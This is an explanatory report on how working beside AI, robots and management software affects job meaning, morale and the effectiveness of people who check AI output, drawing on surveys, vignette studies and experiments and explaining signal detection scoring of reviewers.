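# How working beside AI changes job meaning, morale and the quality of human oversight

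## What oversight, meaning and morale are, and how they are measured

A software developer in 2026 may give an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself towards a goal, a task that would once have taken a full working day. The agent writes and tests the code. The developer reads it, approves it or sends it back, and answers to the employer if it later fails. The developer therefore uses AI and also has to catch its mistakes. The job now involves more reading and less writing, fewer questions to colleagues, and long stretches in which nothing is wrong.

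Labour economists and organisational psychologists study how working beside AI affects morale and the meaning of work. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, examine how well people catch a machine's errors. The question connecting the two fields is whether people who find their work emptier or lonelier also become worse at catching errors, and if so, by how much.

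The developer's case is becoming common. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing, found that when firms adopt generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), professional and technical workers increasingly supervise a process they used to do themselves. Supervising jobs vary widely in quality. Running a nuclear plant has a reputation as interesting, well-paid but intense work, while tending automated equipment in a factory often pays less, and employers find those jobs harder to fill. Generative AI may produce a similar range, from tedious review of machine-written text to work that requires interpretation and troubleshooting.

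### Two things called oversight

In writing on AI safety and law, oversight means a person checking what an AI system does, with the power to correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene to reduce risk. The EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, uses the word in this sense.

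Research on job quality sometimes uses "oversight" to mean a manager or machine watching workers, rather than people checking AI. *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) compared human supervisors, an AI system and a combination of the two for monitoring factory workers' safety, and called the supervisors' part "human oversight". "Worker monitoring" is a clearer name. The distinction matters because a finding that workers dislike being monitored by AI doesn't show how well they would check an AI. A worker can also be in both positions at once, reviewing an AI's output while software times the review.

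Human oversight requires more than putting a person beside a machine. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes and is not just a symbolic gesture. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They also distinguish three jobs an overseer may have: taking over when the system fails, spotting bad outputs and overriding them, and working with the system so well that the pair does better than either alone. Spotting bad outputs is the easiest to score.

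Morale can affect oversight through the four conditions for effectiveness that Sterz and colleagues (2024) set out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. An overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control of their own faculties (they are not exhausted, for instance) and the intention to do the job properly. Changes in the job can plausibly affect all four. Unused skills may fade, which weakens the overseer's knowledge; fatigue weakens their control; and a person who sees no point in the work may stop trying. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) argue on these grounds in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that effective oversight depends on motivation and meaning as well as on understanding and control. Their argument rests on psychological theory and on workshops with four groups of three people, so it gives a reason to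 expect a link but does not estimate its size.

### Robots, management software, assistants and agents

Evidence comes from three settings. In factories and warehouses, people work with industrial robots and, more recently, with cobots, which are robots built to share a workspace with people. Under algorithmic management, software assigns, paces, monitors or evaluates the work, so the worker is mainly the one being observed. In offices, people use AI assistants, which answer or draft one step at a time when asked, and AI agents, which may take many steps between human checks. Much of the research on technology and workers' health concerns robots, while supervising AI agents is a job that barely existed a few years ago. Applying a result from one setting to another requires justification each time.

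By late 2026, AI agents had spread widely among large companies and programmers, but much less elsewhere. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), based on the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share in smaller organisations stayed at 22%. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow of 1,100 technology professionals in 177 countries, which found a sharp rise in the use of agents at work. Most respondents' organisations still limited what agents were allowed to do alone, and 82% of respondents worried about accuracy and security.

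AI of any kind takes up little of the US workforce's time overall. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 16% of US employees used AI daily in August and 32% used it at least a few times a week. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a national tracker that found 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May, but that it accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours. A national average can therefore show little change even if the heaviest users' jobs have changed a great deal.

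It is harder to learn from such surveys how closely users check AI outputs. In July, the research group Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed US adults, who said they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits and heavily reworked or redid 5%. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) rightly treats these figures as a weak guide to quality. People may edit little because the outputs are good or because they do not check them closely.

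### Meaning, satisfaction and morale

Work meaningfulness is how far a person finds their work significant and worthwhile. Job satisfaction is a broader evaluation of the job, including pay, conditions and what the person expected of it. A nurse can find the work deeply meaningful but the conditions miserable, and someone in a comfortable job can be content even if the work seems pointless. Morale is a less precise term that covers satisfaction, motivation, engagement and freedom from burnout, so a claim about morale is clear only if it is clear what was measured.

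These measures move together, but not closely, so a technology could lower one without changing another. *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care about It* (Nikolova and Cnossen, 2020) analysed answers from 48,420 employees in 30 European countries, collected in 2005, 2010 and 2015. Its meaningfulness index runs from 0 to 100 and combines two statements, one about doing useful work and one about the feeling of work well done. The index had a correlation of 0.33 with satisfaction with working conditions and between 0.1 and 0.4 with stress, engagement and enthusiasm, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

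Most explanations of why work feels meaningful start from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed in the 1980s. It holds that people are motivated from within when their work satisfies three needs: autonomy (having a say over their work), competence (feeling capable at it) and relatedness (being connected to others through it). Nikolova and Cnossen measured autonomy with questions about, for example, the freedom to choose methods, change the pace or take a break. They measured competence with questions about skills, problem-solving and learning, and relatedness with questions about help and support from colleagues and the boss.

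Their best-known result, which Nikolova repeats in 2026, is that the three needs explain about 60% of the variation in meaningfulness, with relatedness contributing most. That 60% is a share of the variation their statistical model explains, which is 20.5% of the differences between workers, so the needs account for roughly 12% of all the variation. Income, benefits, job insecurity, career prospects and working hours together account for about 13% of the explained variation, so they still matter far less than the needs. In the same model, a worker who scores ten points higher on relatedness scores about 1.9 points higher on meaningfulness. The figure is 1.4 points for autonomy and 0.4 for competence, though the competence figure may be too low because answers to the competence questions are not very consistent with one another.

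On these figures, a machine that leaves someone with less contact with other people and less say in their work would make that work somewhat less meaningful, but would not remove all its meaning.

### Scoring a checker

Suppose an AI agent produces 500 outputs, 10 of them wrong. A person checks all 500 and flags 8 of the wrong outputs and 20 of the correct ones. The catch rate, the share of errors that the checker finds, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the checker flags, is 20 out of 490, or about 4%. Only 8 of the 28 flags are right, or about 29%. This is because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by so much that even a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than catches.

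A colleague who approves everything without reading it would be right 98% of the time but catch no errors. The careful checker, with 2 misses and 20 false alarms, is right only 95.6% of the time. The colleague therefore scores higher on overall accuracy, even though careful checking cuts the share of wrong outputs among those approved from 2% to 0.4%.

| Checker | Errors caught (of 10) | Good outputs flagged (of 490) | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Flags that are right | Decisions that are right |
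|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | no flags | 98.0% |
| Careful | 8 | 20 | 80% | 4.1% | 29% | 95.6% |
| Reluctant to flag | 5 | 2 | 50% | 0.4% | 71% | 98.6% |

The reluctant checker in the last row has the highest accuracy of the three but misses half the errors. The careful checker catches three more errors than the reluctant one but raises 18 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing one error is worse than raising six false alarms.

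Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose scoring oversight with signal detection theory, a method for judging how well someone tells a signal from noise. It splits performance into two parts. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the person wants before raising a flag. With z standing for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve,

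d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

For the careful checker, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.041) is −1.74, so d′ is about 2.6 and c about 0.45. The reluctant checker has almost the same d′, 2.6, but a c of 1.3. The two can tell good from bad almost equally well, but the reluctant checker needs to be much surer before speaking up.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies this split to analysts who work with AI. A system that recommended an answer changed how much evidence the analysts wanted, while hypothesis-driven assistance left that amount close to its level without AI. Accuracy alone would not have shown the difference. The split also matters for studying morale. Tired checkers may read less well and lose sensitivity, while discouraged ones may still see the errors but stop flagging them. These two problems would need different remedies,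 and accuracy alone would not show which one was present.

### What each kind of study can show

Researchers can survey tens of thousands of people about jobs they really hold, but surveys are weak evidence of cause. Nikolova and Cnossen say their results are correlations, since people who care about meaning may choose jobs that offer it, and people who find their work meaningful may put in more effort and earn more autonomy. The median worker also scores about 90 out of 100 on their index, which leaves little room to register higher levels of meaning. Following the same people over time helps researchers identify causes. Nikolova cites one such analysis, of German workers between 2000 and 2020, in which working with AI lowered job satisfaction by about 0.05 standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far people typically differ from the average and lets researchers compare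 effects measured on different scales. An effect of 0.1 SD is small and 0.8 SD is large.

A vignette study tests for causal effects by asking people to judge an imagined workplace. Nikolova told 2,172 Dutch adults about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker whose factory was introducing a new safety system. Respondents were randomly assigned to read that trained supervisors, AI or both would do the monitoring. The descriptions were otherwise identical, so any difference between the groups must come from who monitors. Respondents thought the worker would find the job less meaningful under AI than under human supervisors, by 0.11 SD, and less satisfying, by 0.15 SD. Earlier work found that answers to vignettes often match real decisions, but these respondents were guessing at somebody else's feelings, and only about half of them had a job at the time. The drop in satisfaction is three times the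 German figure. Nobody can say how much of that difference comes from imagining the change instead of living through it, because the countries, technology and methods also differ.

In laboratory experiments, people do small but real tasks. Nikolova and Cnossen describe two experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues, in which participants searched pages for repeated letters or assembled Lego models, and the experimenters either acknowledged the finished product or destroyed it. Participants did more work, and for less pay, when the experimenters acknowledged it. The laboratory is also useful for studying oversight, because the experimenter plants the errors and so knows exactly which ones a checker missed. But measuring a catch rate precisely takes many errors. Someone who finds 8 out of 10 might, allowing for luck, have a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Experimenters can plant more,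 but then errors become more common than they are at work. Checking for an hour for a participant fee is also very different from doing it as a job for months.

Field experiments also use random assignment, but in a working organisation, where some employees get the new tool and others wait. The work has real consequences, and the study can run for months. But researchers don't have a set of correct answers to check the work against, so they can't tell how many mistakes went unnoticed unless someone plants errors or has experts recheck a sample. Results from one firm may also reflect its managers as much as its software.

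Usage logs, the records software keeps of each approval, edit and pause, cover far more people than any experiment and do not depend on memory. They do not record whether the work felt worthwhile, and they are easy to misread as evidence of how carefully people check the AI's work. If 2% of an agent's actions are wrong, a person who rejects exactly those actions and a person who rejects 2% at random both have an approval rate of 98%.

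## When robots and software set the pace of work

An industrial robot works best when parts arrive in the same place, the same way round and at regular intervals, so a company that installs one usually standardises the work around it. Robots are also expensive, and Turja, Särkikoski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Job well robotized!* that firms tend to tie workers' pace to the machine's to earn back the investment.

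A packer who used to choose which boxes to do first now feeds a machine that takes one box after another at a fixed speed. The packer loses autonomy over the order, method and speed of the work. Standardised work also brings fewer surprises, so the packer has fewer problems to solve, learns less and may feel less competent. The remaining tasks can be loading, clearing jams and watching the machine. These are harder to find meaningful because they have little visible connection to the finished product.

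Robots can also improve jobs by taking over heavy, dirty and dangerous tasks, and the people who used to do them may move on to more interesting work. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) cites research that links robots to fewer workplace injuries in the United States and to less physically intense work in Germany.

They also describe a study by Barrett and colleagues of a hospital pharmacy where a drug-dispensing robot had both effects. The pharmacists received medicines faster, had more time to advise patients and found their jobs more interesting. Their assistants, who had needed to know where every medicine was kept, now only loaded the robot and followed its directions about where each item went. The technicians had done much the same work as the assistants, but they gained skill and status because the robot often stalled and the hospital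 authorised only them to repair it. Some assistants also knew how to fix the robot but weren't allowed to, so they met one condition for effective oversight, the knowledge to deal with a fault, but lacked another, the means to intervene.

### Robots and meaning in 20 European countries

A single pharmacy can show how a job changes, but measuring how often jobs change for the worse takes data from many workplaces. Nikolova and colleagues, in a paper later published in *Research Policy*, looked for such changes across 14 industries in 20 European countries between 2005 and 2021. They combined counts of industrial robots with survey answers from about 26,000 workers. The answers came from the 2010, 2015 and 2021 rounds of the European Working Conditions Survey, each of which sampled different people.

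For each worker, the study has data on how many robots per 10,000 workers the industry had added over a recent four-year period, but not on whether that worker had ever stood next to one. Its meaningfulness index uses the same two statements as Nikolova and Cnossen's. The autonomy index is based on whether workers say they can choose or change the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed. Both indices have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

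Simply comparing industries could be misleading, because a struggling industry might buy robots and put more pressure on its workers at the same time, and people who want meaningful work might avoid factories full of robots. The study therefore used robot adoption in the same industry in the other countries as an instrumental variable, a third quantity that affects robot numbers and should affect workers' feelings only through them. If food factories across the rest of Europe install robots, the likely reason is that food-handling robots have become better or cheaper. Spanish food factories will then tend to install them too, whatever else is happening in Spain. The method uses only the part of Spanish adoption that foreign adoption predicts. It fails if something else, such as a surge in cheap imports, affected the same industry everywhere at once. The paper also acknowledges that the method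 does not solve the problem of people choosing their industry.

With this method, a one-unit increase on the paper's scale of robot adoption was associated with a loss of 0.46 points of meaningfulness and 0.50 points of autonomy. The plain comparison gave smaller losses of 0.26 and 0.17 points. Competence and relatedness also fell, but neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero after adjusting for how easily firms could move an industry's jobs abroad. The same adjustment reduced the estimated loss of meaningfulness by about a third.

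Leaving out any one country made little difference to the result. The effect of robots was also no larger for workers who expected to lose their jobs within six months than for other workers, which suggests that fear of redundancy does not fully explain it.

### How big is the loss?

In the study, doubling robots goes with a 0.9% fall in meaningfulness and a 1% fall in autonomy. For the average rise in robots between 2005 and 2020, the study gives a 3.5% fall in meaningfulness. *Robots make your work less meaningful*, the researchers' summary for the US think tank Brookings, gives 3.4%, presumably because of rounding. Both the 3.5% and 3.4% figures look too high, because the researchers estimated a curve and then extended it as a straight line.

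Their equation for meaningfulness, Y, is

Y = a − 0.459 × asinh(R) + other factors

where R is the number of robots per 10,000 workers that the industry added over four years. The function asinh, the inverse hyperbolic sine, behaves almost like a logarithm when R is large, but it also works when R is zero or negative. As with a logarithm, equal ratios count equally. Going from 10 to 20 has about the same effect as going from 100 to 200, because each step adds ln 2, or 0.69, to asinh(R). Doubling therefore lowers meaningfulness by 0.459 × 0.69, or 0.32 points, which is 0.6% of the average score of 50.

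The 0.9% comes from an elasticity, the percentage change in meaningfulness for a 1% change in robots, which the paper multiplies by 100. This shortcut is accurate only for small changes. The average industry's robot density rose by 389%, for which the shortcut gives a loss of 3.5% (389 × 0.009). A 389% rise multiplies density by 4.89, and the natural logarithm of 4.89 is 1.59. Applying the same coefficient to that logarithm gives a loss of 0.73 points, or 1.5%.

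| Change in robots per worker | Loss of meaningfulness, straight line | Loss, logarithmic | Logarithmic loss in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.03 |
| Median industry, 2005–2020 (+178%) | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.05 |
| Average industry, 2005–2020 (+389%) | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0.07 |
| From food industry to car industry level (+750%) | 6.8% | 2.0% | 0.10 |
| Mining, 2005–2020 (+2,600%) | 23% | 3.0% | 0.15 |

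The last row shows why the straight line cannot hold for large changes. It implies that meaningfulness fell by almost 12 points among miners, more than a full standard deviation, whereas the study describes average meaningfulness within industries as rather stable over the period. Mining also distorts the average of 389%, because the calculation weights all industries equally and mining had a huge percentage rise from a very low base, from about 0.4 robots per 10,000 workers to about 11.

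Every row also has the problem that R counts the robots an industry added, while the percentages describe growth in its total number of robots. A safer estimate uses the average value of asinh(R) among workers in the sample, 1.04. Compared with an industry that added no robots, that exposure goes with a loss of 0.48 points, or about 0.05 SD. Standard deviations are also the better unit because the scale's average of 50 was chosen, and an average of 100 would have halved every percentage change in the score.

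Robots therefore seem to have made work slightly less meaningful, on average, for European workers in these industries. An effect of 0.05 SD would be nearly impossible to notice in one person, although it may combine large losses for some workers with none for others.

### Who kept their autonomy

The loss of autonomy fell mostly on people doing repetitive work. The table gives the estimated change in each index for a one-unit increase on the robot adoption scale, calculated from the results of Nikolova and colleagues.

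| Workers in the same industries | Meaningfulness | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Without repetitive hand or arm movements | −0.39 | −0.12 |
| With repetitive hand or arm movements | −0.48 | −0.85 |
| Not working with computers | −0.46 | −1.30 |
| Working with computers | −0.37 | +0.21 |
| Not dealing with customers or clients | −0.26 | −0.46 |
| Dealing with customers or clients | −0.57 | −0.23 |

People who worked with computers lost no autonomy, and their sense of competence rose. The study treats computer use as a sign that a worker controls the machines, and its Brookings summary describes these workers as the ones who probably control, program or oversee the robots. That is plausible for a machine operator at a screen, but the survey measured only whether people worked with computers, so the group also includes accountants and sales staff who may never go near a robot.

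The results in the meaningfulness column are harder to explain. Computer users kept their autonomy but lost nearly as much meaning as everyone else, and the margin of error is too narrow for computer work to have cancelled that loss. Lost autonomy therefore doesn't seem to be the only reason robots made work less meaningful. People who dealt with customers lost about twice as much meaning as those who did not, but less autonomy. The paper suggests that people draw more meaning from the goals they pursue through their tasks than from the tasks themselves. Its data cannot test this, but if it is true, someone at the controls could have plenty of discretion and still feel that the robot now does the part that mattered.

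The autonomy result also changed over time. One unit of robot adoption was associated with a loss of 0.91 points in the 2010 survey, but only 0.10 in 2021. (The paper describes the 2021 effect as positive, but its coefficients put it just below zero.) Workers and firms may have adapted to robots, but changes in the survey may also have contributed. Interviewers worked by telephone in 2021 because of the pandemic, and 54% of the sample had a tertiary education, against about 30% in the earlier rounds. The loss of meaningfulness persisted in 2021, at 0.38 points.

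Bogusz and Bellani (2025), in *Industrial robots and workers' well-being in Europe*, found that a different group, workers with a medium level of education, reported lower well-being where robots spread, while those with low and high levels reported gains. The losses were larger among women and smaller in countries with strong compensatory social policies, such as generous unemployment benefits. They linked robot density to about 236,000 responses from workers in 24 European countries between 2002 and 2018, and they too used instrumental variables.

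The two teams disagree partly because they measured different things. Bogusz and Bellani asked about life satisfaction, happiness, health and influence over the organisation's policy decisions. A machine operator may never have had a say in company policy to lose, but can still lose the freedom to slow down. Both papers find that averages hide opposite experiences, but they differ on who is better off, so a manager should not assume from either that the least educated workers will suffer most.

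### When the job stays varied

Turja and colleagues tested variety directly, using a 2018 survey of 4,110 Finnish employees. Of these, 535 worked in places that used robots, and 264 worked with a robot themselves. They added up eight answers about satisfaction, relationships at work and meaning to get a single score. The average score was 34.3 in workplaces with robots and 35.2 elsewhere, a gap of roughly 0.17 standard deviations.

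Among people who spent most of their time with robots, scores were about 3.9 points higher for each step up a four-point scale of how varied they found their work. The difference was about 1.7 points among people in the same kinds of workplace who did not handle robots. On these estimates, heavy robot users with monotonous jobs scored much lower than their colleagues, but the gap closed at about the third point on the scale.

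Robots did not usually supply this variety. Among the 97 people who spent more than a quarter of their time with robots, about a quarter said robots had freed them for more interesting tasks, half said robots had not, and the rest could not tell.

The finding about heavy users comes from only about 50 people at one point in time. Contented workers may also be more likely to call their jobs varied. Even so, Turja and colleagues identify a kind of monotony that matters for oversight. When a robot takes over assembly or packing, the worker's remaining job is often to monitor it. Work that once used the hands and several senses then involves only watching, which can be both dull and mentally tiring.

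Cobots might avoid this, since a person and a cobot share the task. *Beyond Task Performance* (2025) compared four levels of robot support in a laboratory experiment. It measured flow (being absorbed in what one is doing) and the sense of agency (the feeling of being the one who makes things happen). The degrees of freedom in its statistical tests imply that it had 26 participants.

| Level of robot support | Flow | Sense of agency |
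|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 4.25 | not compared here |
| Second | 5.23 | 5.21 |
| Third | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Highest | 4.40 | 3.26 |

People found the task more absorbing with some help from the robot than with the least help. At the highest level of help, absorption fell almost to where it had started, and people felt much less in control. Their satisfaction with the result had already levelled off at the second level. A laboratory task cannot show whether these effects last through months of shifts, but the results suggest that a factory should not assume a cobot's most capable setting is best for the person working beside it.

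### Software that assigns, monitors and evaluates

Robots change people's physical tasks, and algorithmic management can impose a similar routine on a delivery driver, a call-centre worker or a nurse, because the software decides who does what, when and how fast. Such software mostly acts as a superior rather than a teammate. *The New Social Image* (2026) describes earlier research in which AI made jobs more meaningful as a teammate and less meaningful as a superior.

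*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (OECD, 2025) reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. It covers fifteen uses of software, from drawing up schedules to tracking location and penalising poor performance. In the United States, 90% of managers said that their firm used at least one, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These rates are high partly because they include tools without any AI, and even software that only collects data about workers.

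The kinds of tool firms use are a better guide to the effect on autonomy. In the four European countries, 69% of managers reported software that gives workers instructions and 67% reported software that monitors them, but only 35% reported software that evaluates them. In American firms, the rate was about 90% for all three kinds, and more than three-quarters of US managers reported ten or more of the fifteen uses in their firms.

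In an OECD survey, 60% of managers thought the software improved their decisions, partly because it gave them more information and more autonomy. They also tended to report higher job satisfaction. The OECD did not survey the workers under them, so its results cannot show whether managers gained discretion at the workers' expense. But the pattern resembles the one in factories, where people who used computers kept their autonomy while people doing repetitive work lost it.

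The same managers have to notice when the software is wrong, such as when it assigns an impossible shift or marks down the wrong employee. Many seem poorly placed to do so. Among managers whose firms used such tools, 27% said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28% said it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong decision. In addition, 27% saw inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health.

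Evidence from workers about the extent of monitoring is more worrying. CEC European Managers' *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026) describes a survey by two EU agencies, Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, in which 75% of participating workers reported constant time tracking. Two-thirds said their employers monitored their communications and screens.

How a firm introduces the software may matter as much as what the software does. FEPS, a European think tank, published a Finnish survey which concluded that algorithmic management need not harm employees' well-being if they know how their employer uses it. Fewer than half the respondents were satisfied with what their employer had told them or felt able to influence decisions about the software. The survey does not establish whether openness protects workers or better employers are simply more open.

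### Safety monitoring by AI

A firm worried about these effects might keep a human supervisor alongside the software. Nikolova tested this in her vignette study of factory safety monitoring, in which one group read about AI and supervisors working together. In every version, the system checked for faulty machinery, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue, and recommended actions such as taking a break.

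Respondents expected the worker's satisfaction to be 0.12 SD lower with AI and supervisors together than with supervisors alone, and meaningfulness to be 0.11 SD lower. With AI alone, the drops were 0.15 and 0.11 SD. Nikolova had predicted that the combination would fall between supervisors alone and AI alone, but it barely differed from AI alone. The results were similar when she kept only the 1,954 people who passed both comprehension checks and did not rush through the survey.

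Respondents saw little difference in how well the three systems would improve safety, but they thought AI would respect the worker's dignity and privacy much less, by about 0.4 SD each, whether or not a supervisor was also involved. This may explain why the supervisor helped so little. People may object to being watched, and adding a supervisor does not stop the AI from monitoring them all day. Nikolova examined dignity and privacy only after the main analysis, so this explanation still needs to be tested separately.

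These are all predictions about an imagined job, and the effects were small. An effect of 0.15 SD is about a sixth of a point on the seven-point scale. Respondents may overestimate how much the worker would mind, because the description draws their attention mainly to the monitoring, or underestimate it, because they will never have to ask a machine's permission to rest. They also did not think the worker deserved higher pay under AI, which is odd if they believed the job had become noticeably worse.

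Evidence from people's own jobs is mixed. Nikolova cites a study of nearly 5,000 UK employees by Soffia and colleagues (2024), in which exposure to AI software was associated with more autonomy and more meaningful work, but also with greater job insecurity. That study covers AI software in general, including tools that help people with their tasks. Workers may reasonably welcome an AI that drafts a report but resent one that monitors them for signs of fatigue.

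### Writing for an AI judge

Employers have a strong financial reason to let AI evaluate work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid $11.67 to have ChatGPT grade every caption in their experiment. Three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each to do the same job and cost $6,480 in total.

In November 2024, the researchers recruited 208 people in the United States online to write the captions. Each person wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 everyday photographs. The researchers told half of them that a graduate student would judge their captions and the other half that ChatGPT would. Neither group knew about the other. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its image under the assigned judge, so participants had nothing to gain from guessing which judge was more lenient. Both ChatGPT and the students then graded all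 the captions out of 9.

| | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Average time per caption, in seconds | 94 | 85 |
| Captions containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from the students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People wrote more for an AI judge, but the results on speed and quality are less straightforward. The difference in speed came from pasting, which the researchers treat as a sign of outside help, often from another AI. Captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long to write as those with it, and once the researchers separated the two kinds, the judge made no difference to speed.

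ChatGPT gave lower grades for quality to the captions that people had written for ChatGPT, while the students graded them slightly higher. The two sets of grades agree only after adjusting for length. The students gave about one extra point for every 100 characters, so the additional 22 characters in these captions should have added about 0.22 points, but the actual gain was 0.10. At equal length, captions written for the AI judge were worse by 0.12 to 0.21 SD, depending on the grading method. But the judge also influenced how much people wrote, and an employer receives the whole caption, so by the students' grades the employer would have lost nothing.

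Participants' feelings about their scores may explain the difference. When asked how happy a high score from their assigned judge made them, apart from the money, those with a human judge averaged 4.41 out of 5 and those with ChatGPT averaged 4.09. This fits the older experiments with Lego models and letter searches, in which people did more work when somebody acknowledged it.

Participants in the study by Almog and colleagues wrote photo captions and were not asked to check an AI's output. If reviewers respond to an automated judge as these writers did, a firm that scores its reviewers with software could get longer comments without closer reading. The captioning task can't show whether this would happen, because it had no planted errors to miss.

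Tennis is a closer comparison, because an umpire's job is to judge correctly. Almog and colleagues cite an earlier study (Almog, Gauriot, Page and Martin, 2024) in which introducing AI review changed both how many mistakes professional umpires made and which kinds. Signal detection theory would predict a shift in the kind of mistake if review changed the umpires' criterion. An umpire who fears one sort of public correction more than another can start calling close balls differently without seeing them any better or worse.

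## When AI writes the draft: ownership, motivation and boredom

In the experiment by Almog and colleagues, some people writing captions pasted in text from elsewhere, so they didn't have to look closely at the photograph and decide what was worth saying about it. For many people, that is the interesting part.

A manager who writes a performance review has to remember what an employee did all year, decide which parts matter and find a fair way to say so. An AI's draft already contains those decisions, so the manager only has to approve, correct or rephrase them. Making fewer choices weakens the manager's autonomy, and solving less of the problem weakens the feeling of competence. The review may be better than one the manager would have written alone, but the manager may lack psychological ownership, the feeling that the work is their own. This matters for oversight because people may feel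 less responsible for errors in work that doesn't seem to be theirs.

### Going back to work without AI

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation*, ran four online experiments in which a total of 3,562 people did ordinary office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review. Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, describes how some participants used ChatGPT for the first task while others worked alone. Everyone then did a second task without AI, so any difference between the groups on that task was an after-effect of using it.

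ChatGPT improved the first piece of work. According to the researchers' summary in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, performance reviews written with it were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone, and emails were warmer. The improvement did not carry over when people moved on to the next task. Their intrinsic motivation (wanting to do something for its own sake) fell by an average of 11%, and their boredom rose by 20%. Both stayed about the same for people who had worked alone throughout.

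The boredom and loss of motivation appeared when participants went back to working alone, not while they were using ChatGPT. They had felt less in control while using it, and their sense of control rose when they returned to solo work. If a loss of control had been the whole problem, motivation should have recovered at the same time. A contrast between the two tasks seems a better explanation. Wu and colleagues argue that AI removes the most demanding part of a task, which is often also the most stimulating, and that people notice the difference when they work alone again. People may also resent having to do slowly what they have just seen done quickly.

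These percentages, like those in the European robot study, depend on how the rating scale is numbered, so they are hard to compare with other results. The researchers also warn of disengagement and burnout over time, but this is a forecast because their experiments followed people only from one task to the next.

Many reviewers make this kind of switch every day. Someone might draft emails with AI all morning and then have to read a contract line by line. If the boredom carried over, they would read the contract less attentively. This is an inference, because the participants were writing and brainstorming and had no errors to find.

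### Copying from the AI or working with it

How much people lose may depend on how much they leave to the AI. Lee, Yin, Jia and Cheryl Wakslak tested this in an experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, they recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management and gave them writing tasks like those in their jobs. For the first task, some wrote unaided, some used AI to work through their own ideas, and some copied and pasted the AI's output. Everyone wrote the second task unaided.

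After the first task, people who had copied from the AI felt nearly 20% less ownership than people who had written unaided. They also found the work nearly 10% less meaningful and were nearly 10% less confident that they could do such a task without AI. People who had worked through their ideas with the AI scored about the same as those who had written unaided. The copiers' sense of meaning and confidence remained lower after the second task, even though they had written that one themselves.

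Yet the copiers rated their enjoyment of the first task and their satisfaction with the result up to 29% higher than people who wrote unaided did. After the second task, their satisfaction with the result was 21% lower. A firm that asked its staff about a new AI tool on the first day might therefore hear that they liked it, but would learn little about whether they still felt the work was theirs. Lee and colleagues also surveyed people about their real work and found similar patterns in tasks other than writing.

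The same technology could therefore reduce people's sense of ownership by a fifth or hardly at all, depending on how they used it. US workers in Epoch AI's survey said they edited AI outputs little, so copying may be common at work, but someone who thought hard about their request to the AI might also have little to change.

Copying takes less effort than collaborating, so Lee's experiment cannot show whether people missed the effort or the chance to use their own ideas. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, come closer to separating the two. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI and, on another day, a second one with ChatGPT. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working:

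| Way of working | Ideas and outline | Drafting and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | AI | AI |
| Leading the ideas | Student | AI |
| Working jointly | Student and AI | Student and AI |

Students in the confirming group could accept or reject what the AI wrote but were not allowed to offer ideas. All three groups took about the same amount of time, so confirming saved none. Relative to the students' own unaided stories, the change in quality was 0.43 points worse on a seven-point scale for confirmers than for students who worked jointly with the AI. In essays about the experience, confirmers expressed less pride in their stories than the other two groups, and one described feeling "super removed from the content of the story".

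Students who planned the story and left the drafting to the AI did about as well as those who worked jointly. Handing over the draft therefore seems to do a writer little harm if the ideas are still the writer's own. The evidence on satisfaction is weaker than the evidence on quality. Confirmers' rating of how flexible the process was fell from 5.10 to 4.31 out of 7, but chance could explain why their rating changed differently from the other groups' ratings. Confirmers also didn't complain about lost authorship noticeably more often than the others.

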